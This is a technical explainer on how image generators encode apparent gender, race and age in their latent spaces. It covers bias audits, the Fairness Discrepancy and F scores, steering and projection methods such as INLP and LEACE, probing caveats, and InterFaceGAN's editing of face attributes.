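# How image generators encode gender, race and age in their latent spaces, and what editing those directions does to biased outputs

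## Image generators, their latent spaces and the measures of bias

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, usually together with a written prompt, into a picture. Developers train these networks on very large collections of images and captions, mostly from the web, and the networks learn which people tend to appear in which roles. A picture generated from the prompt "a photo of a doctor" shows a person of a particular apparent gender, age and race, even though the prompt specifies none of them. Over many requests, some kinds of people appear far more often than others. The network encodes much of the information behind this skew in a fairly orderly way, so adding a suitable list of numbers to its internal values can make a generated face look older, more feminine or darker-skinned. This offers a way to correct skewed outputs without retraining the generator.

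In this field, gender, race and age are labels that a classifier or human annotator gives the person in a picture, usually from a short fixed list. A generated person has no actual identity to check these labels against.

### From random numbers to a face

The generative adversarial network (GAN) is the older design. Its generator computes a whole image in a single pass from one random vector, which is 512 numbers long in the StyleGAN family. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real photographs, while the generator learns to make that harder. Only the generator is used after training. The same vector always produces the same face, apart from fine details such as individual hairs.

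A diffusion model reaches its image gradually. Training starts from a real image x₀ and mixes in random noise ε, by a rule that Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out along with the rest of the process:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The factor ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, so the image fades and noise replaces it. The network receives the noisy image and learns to estimate the noise in it. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at a time, often over 20 to 50 steps. Most current systems do this on a compressed version of the image. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, for instance, a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position represents a 512 by 512 pixel image, and a decoder converts the grid to pixels at the end.

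The prompt enters through a text encoder, a network that turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector. Many generators use the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to place images and their captions close together in one shared space. At each step the denoising network typically makes one prediction with the prompt and another with an empty prompt, and the system then exaggerates the difference between the two. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, give the rule, whose name is classifier-free guidance:

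ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(xₜ, prompt) − w · ε(xₜ, empty prompt)

A larger guidance weight w increases the prompt's influence on the image by scaling up the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt. That difference includes whatever the network associates with the word "doctor", so guidance can strengthen an association with men as well as one with white coats.

In older diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the denoising network is a U-Net. It shrinks the image grid in stages, processes it at its smallest in a middle layer, and then enlarges it again, while skip connections carry fine detail from the shrinking stages to the enlarging ones. The middle layer's activations are called the U-Net bottleneck, or h-space. Each position in h-space covers a large patch of the picture, so h-space is a natural place to look for broad properties of a face. The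 U-Net also has attention layers at several stages. In self-attention, image positions take information from one another, which helps the two sides of a face match. In cross-attention, they take information from the prompt's tokens without changing the token vectors.

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 replace the U-Net with a multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT), a stack of similar blocks with no narrow middle, or bottleneck. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *FAIRFLOW* that text and image tokens go through the same attention computation in these blocks, so the prompt and the forming image can each alter the other's representation. Stable Diffusion 3 keeps text and image in separate streams that meet in attention, while FLUX.1-dev starts the same way and merges them into one stream in its later blocks. Both models also replace the noise schedule with a straight path between noise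 and image, and the network predicts a velocity, the change that moves the current state along that path. Gender is harder to look for in an MM-DiT because it has neither a bottleneck nor separate cross-attention layers, the two places where most earlier work had looked.

### Latent spaces and directions

The latent space of an image generator is the set of internal vectors from which, or through which, it makes an image. For example, a GAN might generate the face of a man of about thirty from a point z, which is a list of 512 numbers, and nearby points give similar faces. A direction is another vector, d, with the same number of entries. If moving from z to z + αd makes the man look forty for a small positive α, sixty for a larger one and like a teenager for a negative one, while he remains recognisably the same man, then d is a direction for apparent age. Often the move also changes other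 features, such as adding glasses along with the wrinkles or lightening his skin. Researchers call this entanglement, and it causes most of the difficulty in using directions to correct bias.

A diffusion model has several latent spaces, including the starting noise, the prompt's token vectors, the bottleneck activations at each denoising step, and the image tokens inside each transformer block. Any of them may contain a direction for a property such as gender. Steering adds that direction to the activations while the generator runs. Other methods train a probe to locate the property, or project it out.

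Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, fed the network the same half-noisy image twice at a given step, once with a description such as "old" and once with "young", and subtracted one prediction from the other to get a direction from young to old. They then measured how closely this direction lined up with the one the network follows under an ordinary prompt such as "A photo of an Iranian person". In one example, age and beard took shape within the first three steps and gender at the seventh, and hardly anything changed after the twentieth. They also extrapolated from the first step to a finished image. The result looked like a man with a turban and a beard, even in cases where the final image had neither. These findings suggest that the generator leans towards certain attributes before any face is visible, though they rest on a few illustrated cases and an average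 over 100 samples.

### What generators supply when the prompt is silent

A neutral prompt names no demographic attribute, while an explicit prompt, such as "a photo of a female doctor", names at least one. Even when the prompt is neutral, a realistic image of a face almost inevitably contains cues that viewers read as a gender, an age and a race. The model's training sets the odds of each attribute appearing, and the random starting noise determines which ones appear in a given image. Researchers can estimate those odds by running the same neutral prompt several hundred times with new noise and counting how often each attribute appears.

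The simplest test of this kind uses prompts that name no occupation. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, made 1,600 images with each of two commercial systems from "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". A generator's default is not always male: Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced 93.7% women, while GPT Image 1.5 produced 70.6% men. About 96% of the people from each system were labelled white, and their mean apparent ages were 26.5 years for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT. One prompt is a poor guide to a generator's default, since GPT Image 1.5 produced 99.2% men for "a human being" but only 27.5% for "someone".

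Dehdashtian and colleagues found that men made up 93% of the images of a "doctor" from Stable Diffusion 2, 78% from Stable Diffusion 3 and 93% from FLUX.1-dev. Stable Diffusion 3's share of men rose to 98% for "Indian doctor" and 100% for "Iranian doctor". The researchers suspect that its developers had balanced the data for plain "doctor" after public criticism, and argue that nobody can collect balanced data for every combination of words.

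Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four versions of Stable Diffusion using 20 occupations and 8,000 images. Men made up 77.0% of the people in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Even in ten occupations that they chose as historically female, 57.6% of the images showed men. Women made up 31% of SDXL's hair stylists, compared with 92% of hair stylists in the United States. The share of people labelled white rose from 56.7% in the oldest version to 62.0% in the newest.

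The scene in a prompt also affects the gender of the people generated. In *EmergencyBias*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prompted seven generators for drownings, fires, falls and similar events without describing anyone. The person in danger was male in 86% of the images and the nearest bystander in 69%, a much stronger gender skew than in matched everyday scenes. The models differed widely. Averaged over the two roles, the gender split was roughly 95:5 for FLUX.1-dev and 59:41 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. Descriptive details can also shift the split. Plitsis and colleagues report that adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%, while a long description of a doctor with "compassionate eyes" and a warm smile produced 85% women in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

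Naming an attribute in the prompt does not always override the stereotype. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, tested this with 1,831 scenes, each in a neutral version, a version that asks for the stereotype and a version that asks for its opposite. Qwen-Image, an open generator from Alibaba, showed the stereotype in 52% of the neutral images and the opposite in 5%. The benchmark keeps only scenes in which Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype, so these figures do not describe prompts in general. Where all three neutral images had shown the stereotype, requests for it succeeded 97% of the time and requests for the opposite 54%. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", the model drew a man in every image sampled. On the neutral prompts, GPT Image 2 had both the best match to the described scene and the strongest stereotypes of the four models compared, so skill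 at rendering a scene does not by itself reduce stereotyping.

A generator could produce every group equally often and still be biased in how it portrays them, which counts of each group also miss. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) collected 51,300 faces from 27 generators and scored them with automated attractiveness measures. Faces from prompts that said "White" scored highest on average, and those from "Nigerian" scored lowest. These measures have their own biases, but on the main measure the gap between white and Black faces was 0.61 standard deviations in generated images, compared with 0.23 in photographs of real people.

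Outside researchers can tally the images a commercial system produces but cannot access its activations. Experiments on latent directions therefore use models with downloadable weights, mainly the Stable Diffusion versions and FLUX.1, which are older than the newest systems in the audits.

### Training data and amplification

Part of the skew comes from the training images. Shi and colleagues report that P2, a diffusion model trained on the celebrity portraits of the CelebA-HQ dataset, generates about three men for every seven women. P2 takes no prompt, so this imbalance can only come from the portraits and how the network learned from them. Dehdashtian and colleagues looked for an effect of training data by comparing nationalities. Stereotypes were strongest for Iran, which has the fewest internet users of the three countries compared, weaker for Mexico, and weakest for India, which has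 the most. This is only weak evidence for an effect of the data, because there are just three countries and they differ in many ways besides their presence on the web.

It is harder to establish whether a model amplifies bias, meaning that its outputs are more lopsided than its training data. Preethi Seshadri, Sameer Singh and Yanai Elazar tested this for Stable Diffusion in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) by comparing the gender split for occupations in the training images with the split in the outputs. At first the model seemed to amplify the imbalance considerably, but the training captions often stated a person's gender and the test prompts did not. When they compared similar texts, most of the amplification disappeared. Later work, including that of Plitsis and colleagues, tends to cite the paper as evidence that diffusion models amplify bias and to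 leave out this second finding. The "amplification gap" of Gupta and Brown measures something different, because it compares outputs with the American workforce, and the share of scientists who are men may already be far higher in the training images than in that workforce.

### Turning skew into a number

Any measure of bias needs a target. Dehdashtian and colleagues separate two notions that other work often merges. Bias, in their terms, is any departure from equal shares. A stereotype is an excess over the real-world share, and only in the direction of the common belief:

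Ψ = max(0, P(generated) − P(real))

In their turban example, equal shares would put a turban on half of the Iranians depicted, while they estimate the true figure at 0.2%; Stable Diffusion 3 put one on 69%. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses public demographic data as the standard, with prompts that mention places, occupations or surnames. By that standard, Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people more than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo or Flux Schnell did. Studies that edit latent directions mostly take equal shares as the target, a convenient choice that is easy to defend for gender.

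Two scores built on equal shares recur in those studies. Fairness Discrepancy (FD) is the Euclidean distance between the group shares p₁ … pₖ in the outputs and the target. For k groups and equal shares,

FD = √( Σ (pᵢ − 1/k)² )

With two groups, of shares p and 1 − p, both terms equal (p − 0.5)², and the formula shrinks to FD = √2 · |p − 0.5|. Zero means balance. The fairness score F, which Chen and colleagues use, runs the other way:

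F = 1 − Σ |pᵢ − 1/k| / (2(1 − 1/k))

For two groups this is F = 1 − 2 · |p − 0.5|, so that 1 means balance and 0 means that only one group appears. Both scores translate directly into shares:

| Split between two groups | FD | F |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60:40 | 0.141 | 0.80 |
| 70:30 | 0.283 | 0.60 |
| 80:20 | 0.424 | 0.40 |
| 90:10 | 0.566 | 0.20 |
| 96:4 | 0.651 | 0.08 |
| 100:0 | 0.707 | 0 |

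An FD of 0.564 on one prompt therefore means a split of about 90:10. Shi and colleagues report this value for gender in unedited Stable Diffusion, as a mean over the prompts for doctor, firefighter, nurse and receptionist. Two of these prompts lean male and two lean female, but neither FD nor F shows the direction of a split. They calculate gender shares from the classifier's probabilities rather than from a count of labels, so the classifier's uncertainty and errors also affect the score. Chen and colleagues report a gender F of 0.084 for unedited FLUX.1-dev, or about 96:4, and 0.600, or 70:30, after their own intervention.

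FD values are hard to compare across attributes because the maximum depends on the number of groups. FD is highest when every image falls in the same group, and with k groups that maximum is √(1 − 1/k), or 0.707 for two groups, 0.816 for three and 0.866 for four. For the same four Stable Diffusion prompts, Shi and colleagues report 0.564 for gender with two groups, 0.752 for age with three and 0.558 for race with four. These values are 80% of the maximum for gender, 92% for age and 64% for race, so relative to the maximum, gender is more skewed than race even though their raw values are nearly equal.

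With more than two groups, different splits can also produce the same FD. An FD of 0.558 over four groups fits a split of roughly 73:9:9:9, but also one of 68:32:0:0, in which two groups are missing. F has the same endpoints for any number of groups, but different distributions can still produce the same F.

An edit can balance the groups but ruin the pictures, so studies also report other scores. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the mean and covariance of image features in a generated set with those in a set of real photographs, and lower values mean a closer match. CLIP-I is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image before and after the edit, and CLIP-T is the similarity between its vectors for the edited image and the prompt. An edit that changes nothing has a perfect CLIP-I, so Shi and colleagues advise reading it only alongside FD. FID depends heavily on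 the choice of photographs. Shi and colleagues report an FID of 33 for unedited P2 against CelebA-HQ and 120 for unedited Stable Diffusion against FFHQ, another collection of portraits. These scores can't be used to rank the models because the photographs differ, and an FID is informative mainly when compared with the same generator's score before the edit.

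## Finding a direction, adding it and projecting it out

Methods that edit directions in image generators share a few linear algebra operations. Below, h is an activation vector, such as the U-Net bottleneck averaged over all image positions at one denoising step.

### Finding the vector

A probe supplies a direction almost for free. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, generate images from a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a person", record the activations at each layer and denoising step, and let an outside classifier label the finished pictures. They then fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activations:

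P(man | h) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and w holds one weight for each entry of h. The predicted probability changes fastest along w, so the normalised weight vector s = w / ‖w‖ serves as the direction.

A simpler method needs only averages. If μ₁ is the mean activation over images labelled as men and μ₀ the mean over images labelled as women, the direction is

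v = μ₁ − μ₀

Researchers can also compute the two means without a classifier, from explicit prompts such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor". *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for using the difference of means. Someone who edits an activation usually doesn't know how later layers pick up the concept, but of all vectors of length 1, the difference of means has the largest worst-case effect across the linear encodings that the theorem admits. This guarantee covers only the concept being edited, and the same edit may change other attributes.

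The probe and the difference of means can give different directions for the same data. For two normally distributed groups with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). Suppose one coordinate tracks face shape and another tracks clothing, and men score higher by 1 on the first and by 0.5 on the second. Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The difference of means is then (1, 0.5), but the probe's weights are proportional to (1, 0), because clothing adds no information about gender once face shape is known. Adding the difference of means therefore changes both the face and the clothing, while adding the probe's vector changes only the face.

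It is also possible to learn the vector by optimisation, as Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, do. They generate images from "a photo of a female face" and add noise to them. The frozen generator then has to remove the noise with only the prompt "a photo of a face" and a vector c, which the system adds to the U-Net bottleneck at every step. The only thing that training can change is c:

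c* = argmin over c of Σ ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, "a photo of a face", c)‖²

Here ε is the true noise and ε_θ is the generator's estimate. The error falls when c supplies what the shorter prompt leaves out, which is mostly that the face is female. Finding c this way requires no classifier or human labels. But if the generator's "female" faces are also younger than its other faces, c can reduce the error further by encoding youth as well, and no term in the formula penalizes this.

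### Adding it and projecting it out

Steering is a single addition,

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. For a unit vector u, the coordinate of h along u is the dot product u · h, and adding αu raises that coordinate by exactly α whatever its value was before. Large additions also lengthen h, which can push it outside the range that later layers encountered in training. Chen and colleagues therefore rescale the result to the original length, multiplying h′ by ‖h‖ / ‖h′‖.

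Projection deletes the coordinate instead. For a single unit vector the formula is h′ = h − (u · h)u. If h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the coordinate is 2 and the result is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component left along u. To remove several directions at once, one collects them as the columns of a matrix U and computes

h′ = (I − UUᵀ)h

The columns must have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. Vectors for "male" and "female", or for five racial groups, generally don't meet these conditions, so a standard procedure called Gram–Schmidt first replaces them with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace.

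Neither operation alone decides how many men and women appear. For that, Li and colleagues draw a group at random for each image and steer towards it:

k ~ Categorical(1/K, …, 1/K), then h′ = h + c_k

With K = 2 groups, this means tossing a fair coin before each picture and adding the "male" or "female" vector accordingly. Unequal probabilities would suit a different target, such as each group's share of the workforce.

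### An example with CEOs and nurses

A toy generator with a single gender coordinate shows how these operations differ. The coordinate follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, N(1, 1), for the prompt "CEO" and N(−1, 1) for "nurse". The generator draws a man whenever the value is positive, so men appear in 84% of CEO images and 16% of nurse images. With equal numbers of each prompt, half of the people generated are men. Before any editing, the Fairness Discrepancy is therefore 0 for the pooled images, although it is 0.48 for each prompt separately.

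| Edit to the gender coordinate | CEOs who are men | Nurses who are men | Both prompts pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| Subtract 1 from every sample | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| Add +1 or −1 at random | 74% | 26% | 50% |
| Add +2 or −2 at random | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| Add +3 or −3 at random | 51% | 49% | 50% |
| Project to 0, then add +α or −α at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Subtracting 1 balances the CEO images but makes the nurse images more biased, because a constant shift can correct only one starting bias. Random steering moves both prompts towards balance if it is strong enough to override each prompt's bias. At a strength of 1, a CEO image pushed towards "woman" still shows a man half the time.

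Real prompts lean further than these. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) counted 3.0% women among 1,000 Stable Diffusion 1.5 images of a CEO and 0.7% men among 1,000 of a nurse. In the toy model, these shares correspond to means of about 1.9 and −2.5. Random steering at strength 3 would then leave 57% men among CEOs and 35% among nurses, and bringing both within roughly three points of balance would take a strength of about 4. Additions that large are more likely to damage the picture. Projecting first removes the prompt's lean, so the addition doesn't have to overcome it. This is one reason *EquiSteer* clears the attribute before injecting a new one.

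The table omits projection on its own because the toy model then puts every sample at 0, on the boundary between a man and a woman, which gives no definite result. In a real generator, other coordinates that correlate with gender would then determine the person's apparent gender. If the activations for "CEO" still encode short hair and a suit, the person may come out male as often as before, or the face may be ambiguous. Erasing a direction is therefore a different goal from balancing the outputs, which requires every image to show some group, in the right proportions across many images, rather than activations from which the group can no longer be inferred.

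Most work on erasure in image generators has a third goal, to stop a concept from appearing at all. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) describes how projection inside the cross-attention layers can do this, using nudity as its example. A method that did this to "man" would produce only women. The benchmark *EMMA* (2025) tested five erasure methods on objects, celebrities, art styles, sexual content and copyrighted material, and found that the generators still produced an erased concept when a prompt described it indirectly. Some of the methods also increased gender and ethnicity bias compared with the unedited model.

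*Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues, 2025) describes a debiasing procedure that keeps the denoising process away from the latent regions of biased concepts. The paper reports less gender, ethnicity and age bias for nurses, firefighters and CEOs. In the toy model, moving away from one region is always a shift in the same direction, so a shift that reduces bias for CEOs would increase it for nurses unless the region to avoid depends on the prompt.

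### The warning from word embeddings

Researchers tried projection on language before images. A word embedding gives each word a vector, and words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by its coordinate along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They set this coordinate to zero for every word that is not gendered by definition, so that "nurse" was equally close to "she" and "he".

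Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender bias survived the edit. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding and grouped their edited vectors into two clusters without using labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 edited word vectors predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% on unedited vectors. For professions, the correlation between a word's original bias and the number of male-biased words among its neighbours fell only from 0.747 to 0.606.

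This happens because projection removes only one coordinate out of hundreds, so most distances between words hardly change. "Nurse" is no longer close to "she", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. They also tested an embedding that other researchers had trained from scratch to confine gender to a single coordinate. With that coordinate removed, the same kind of classifier still reached 96.5% accuracy.

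One response was to remove more directions. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict gender, then projects the vectors so that the classifier's output no longer varies with the word. It repeats both steps on the projected vectors until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label. One round is not enough in the toy example with face and clothing, because the first probe has weights (1, 0) and projecting out that direction leaves the groups 0.5 apart on clothing, where a second probe can distinguish them.

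After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, and the two-cluster test no longer separated the words by gender. Removing many directions mattered, and so did learning them from data. Ten rounds of INLP reduced linear accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions taken from hand-picked pairs such as "mother" and "father" left it at 80.7%. But Gonen and Goldberg's objection still partly held. A small neural network could recover gender with 85.0% accuracy, and the correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours was 0.734, down from 0.852.

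INLP can also remove more than it needs to. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) projected out only the difference between the two group means. This single step was about as effective as 35 rounds of INLP at stopping linear classifiers from telling the groups apart, and it changed the rest of the space less.

### What LEACE guarantees

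A theorem in *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) explains why one projection can be enough. The paper calls a set of vectors linearly guarded for an attribute when no linear predictor does better than a constant guess under any convex loss function. The theorem shows that this holds exactly when every group has the same mean vector or, equivalently, when every coordinate has zero covariance with the group labels. Projecting out the difference between two group means makes the means equal, which meets this condition in a single step, whereas projecting out a probe's weight vector usually does not.

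Many edits make the means equal, and the LEACE method picks the one that changes the vectors least, in mean squared distance. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

The matrix W whitens the data, rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. P is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened covariances between the vectors and the labels, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For two groups, LEACE removes one dimension.

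Belrose and colleagues tested this on a classifier that predicted people's professions from BERT vectors of their short biographies. Erasing gender from the vectors lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often it identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. Linear guarding therefore did not make the classifier equally accurate for men and women within each profession, even though the classifier was linear.

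The theorem does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose that one coordinate is 0 for every man, −1 for half of the women and +1 for the other half. Both groups have mean 0, so a linear classifier cannot separate them, but squaring the coordinate separates them perfectly. *Representation Surgery* (2024) points out that the least-squares optimal edit for matching the groups' means leaves their covariances unchanged, and proposes a version that matches the covariances too. This limitation matters for image generators because the layers that follow an edited activation are nonlinear. Even after perfect linear erasure in the U-Net bottleneck, the rest of the U-Net may still recover gender, and the skip connections bypass the bottleneck.

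Pooling different prompts can also mix occupation into the gender direction. In the toy example, 84% of the men are CEOs and 84% of the women are nurses, so the difference between the mean activations of men and women includes 68% of the difference between CEOs and nurses. Projecting out this direction would partly erase occupation, and adding it would make a nurse look more like a CEO. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed the opposite failure, in which gender is removed from vectors across all professions but can still be detected among nurses alone. So when they worked with biographies, they trained each of INLP's classifiers on one randomly chosen profession.

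He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when a task label such as occupation is associated with an attribute such as gender, erasing the attribute so that no linear classifier can detect it, both overall and within each task label, also erases the linear information about the task. They tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, using embeddings of its celebrity portraits from four image-recognition models rather than activations from a generator. After erasure, the attribute was still detectable within the task groups in all four models. Their alternative equalises the means within each task group, but the task label can still be used to partly predict the attribute. This suits a generator better because the prompt has to keep its meaning. Subtracting the activations for "a female CEO" from those for "a male CEO" follows the same logic, because the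 occupation cancels out.

### Whether the generator uses what a probe can find

High probe accuracy shows that an attribute can be predicted from the activations, but not that the generator uses it. One reason is that the probe may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this with probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Their control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising the words. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored about the same on the real task (97.3%), but it was much better at memorising and scored 92.8% on the control task, so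 its selectivity was only 4.5.

In the survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) notes that this control suits properties of single words and is harder to apply elsewhere. In image generators, the same prompts recur, and a probe could memorise them. A probe that had learned only to tell "CEO" from "nurse" would predict gender with 84% accuracy in the toy example, and with 98% accuracy using the actual shares from Stable Diffusion 1.5. High accuracy over a mixture of occupations is therefore weak evidence that a direction encodes gender. A fairer test trains and evaluates the probe within one prompt, or holds some occupations back for evaluation. Even a careful design may not isolate the attribute completely. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) built a setting as favourable as possible to learning one concept alone, and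 the probe still gave weight to other features.

A network may also carry information that it doesn't use to produce its output. Belinkov describes experiments in which a property had the same value in every training example, making it useless for the task, yet a probe could still predict it from the trained model's activations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing it and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. The paper applied INLP to BERT, which predicts words in a sentence. Removing coarse parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. A linear probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing this property left word prediction at 94.2%, slightly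 above the original 94.0%. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing the same property lowered accuracy slightly, so the model made some use of it. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance for the task, though six is a small sample.

The answer also depends on how one removes the property. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment for parts of speech, INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its greatest effect at layer 6 of BERT, while LEACE removed 17 and had its greatest effect at layer 11. Much of the earlier damage may have come from deleting unrelated information.

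A more direct test for an image generator is to add the direction, generate pictures and count the labels, with a random direction of the same length as a control. The result can be negative even when the probe is accurate. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) added probe directions at many stages of a model's training and found that properties become readable before edits along the same directions have any effect. A positive result shows that the direction can change the output, but not that the unedited generator relies on it when it turns "CEO" into a man, since a large enough edit may override what normally determines gender elsewhere in the network. Deleting the direction is also inconclusive. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether the model needs the property. The same information is often available along other directions, which is why INLP takes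 many rounds.

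## Gender, age and skin tone in the latent space of GANs

Researchers first learned to find and edit demographic directions in GANs, mostly between 2016 and 2022. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in most uses, but GANs remain the simplest case to study because a single vector determines nearly the whole face.

### The smile vector

An online service that added smiles to photographs or removed them provided an early example of entanglement. Its creator, White (2016), computed a "smile vector" in *Sampling Generative Networks* as the difference of means between smiling and unsmiling faces in CelebA. Removing a smile with this vector also made the face look more masculine.

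Subtracting the smile vector makes a face more masculine because men made up about 35% of the smiling faces in CelebA and 48% of the unsmiling ones. If smiling and gender contribute separately to a latent vector, the smile vector includes about 13% of the difference between the average man and the average woman, pointing towards "woman". Subtracting it moves a face towards "man" by the same amount. White cancelled the gender term by duplicating images until the attributes were balanced and then recomputing the means, without changing the generator. In the paper's example, which uses a variational autoencoder (another kind of generator with a latent space), this removed the smile without adding masculine features.

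Annotators' habits can also distort a direction. Subtracting a blur vector to sharpen a face also brightened it, and White suspected that annotators were more likely to label dark pictures as blurry. CelebA has no brightness label he could use to balance the data, so he blurred a set of images artificially and computed the vector from the difference between the blurred and original versions.

### InterFaceGAN

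Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, introduced a more systematic procedure, InterFaceGAN. They used PGGAN, a GAN trained on CelebA-HQ, to generate faces from 500,000 random latent vectors. A classifier then scored every face for gender, age, smile, eyeglasses and pose. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, because the classifier is unreliable on ambiguous cases such as middle-aged people.

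On 70% of these faces they fitted a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary, or hyperplane, and leaves as wide a margin as it can. For gender, the latent vectors of men lie mostly on one side of the hyperplane and those of women on the other. The unit vector n perpendicular to it serves as the direction, and the edit is z + αn. The accuracy of each hyperplane depends heavily on the faces used to test it:

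| Accuracy of the hyperplane | Gender | Age | Eyeglasses | Smile | Pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 held-out faces with extreme scores | 98.7% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| 480,000 remaining faces | 84.2% | 75.3% | 80.1% | 78.5% | 90.3% |

A flat boundary thus separates clear cases almost perfectly but ordinary faces much less well. Some of the errors in the second row may come from the classifier that supplied the labels.

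PGGAN's latent vectors follow a standard normal distribution, so the coordinate n · z does too, and α is measured in standard deviations. Small edits near the boundary kept the person recognisable, but past a distance of about 5 the face no longer looked like the same person. Fewer than one in a million random samples lie that far from the boundary.

The normal distribution also gives the angle between two directions a meaning. The correlation between the coordinates n₁ · z and n₂ · z equals the cosine n₁ᵀn₂, so directions that are not perpendicular should belong to attributes that occur together in the images. Shen and colleagues compared the two quantities, with "male", "old" and "wearing eyeglasses" as the positive ends:

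| Pair of attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and age | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and smile | −0.10 | −0.08 |

An extended version of the work, *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), found similar correlations in the CelebA-HQ photographs, where older men wear glasses more often. The entanglement therefore seems to come largely from the training data. The same classifier labelled both the photographs and the generated faces, which slightly weakens this evidence. If it tended to label people with glasses as older, that error would appear in both sets of labels.

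### Conditional editing

With a cosine of 0.49, ageing a woman's face also pushes it towards "man". To prevent this, Shen and colleagues subtract from the age direction n₁ its component along the gender direction n₂:

n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂

This technique, called conditional manipulation, applies the projection to the editing direction rather than to the latent vector, so the face keeps its original gender coordinate.

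In a two-dimensional example, the gender direction is n₂ = (1, 0), the age direction is n₁ = (0.49, 0.87), and a woman's gender coordinate is −0.5. Adding 2n₁ raises her age coordinate by 2, but it also raises her gender coordinate by 0.98, to 0.48, which is on the male side of the boundary. Adding twice the corrected direction, (0, 0.87), leaves her gender coordinate at −0.5 and raises her age coordinate by 1.52. Raising it by 2 takes a strength of about 2.6.

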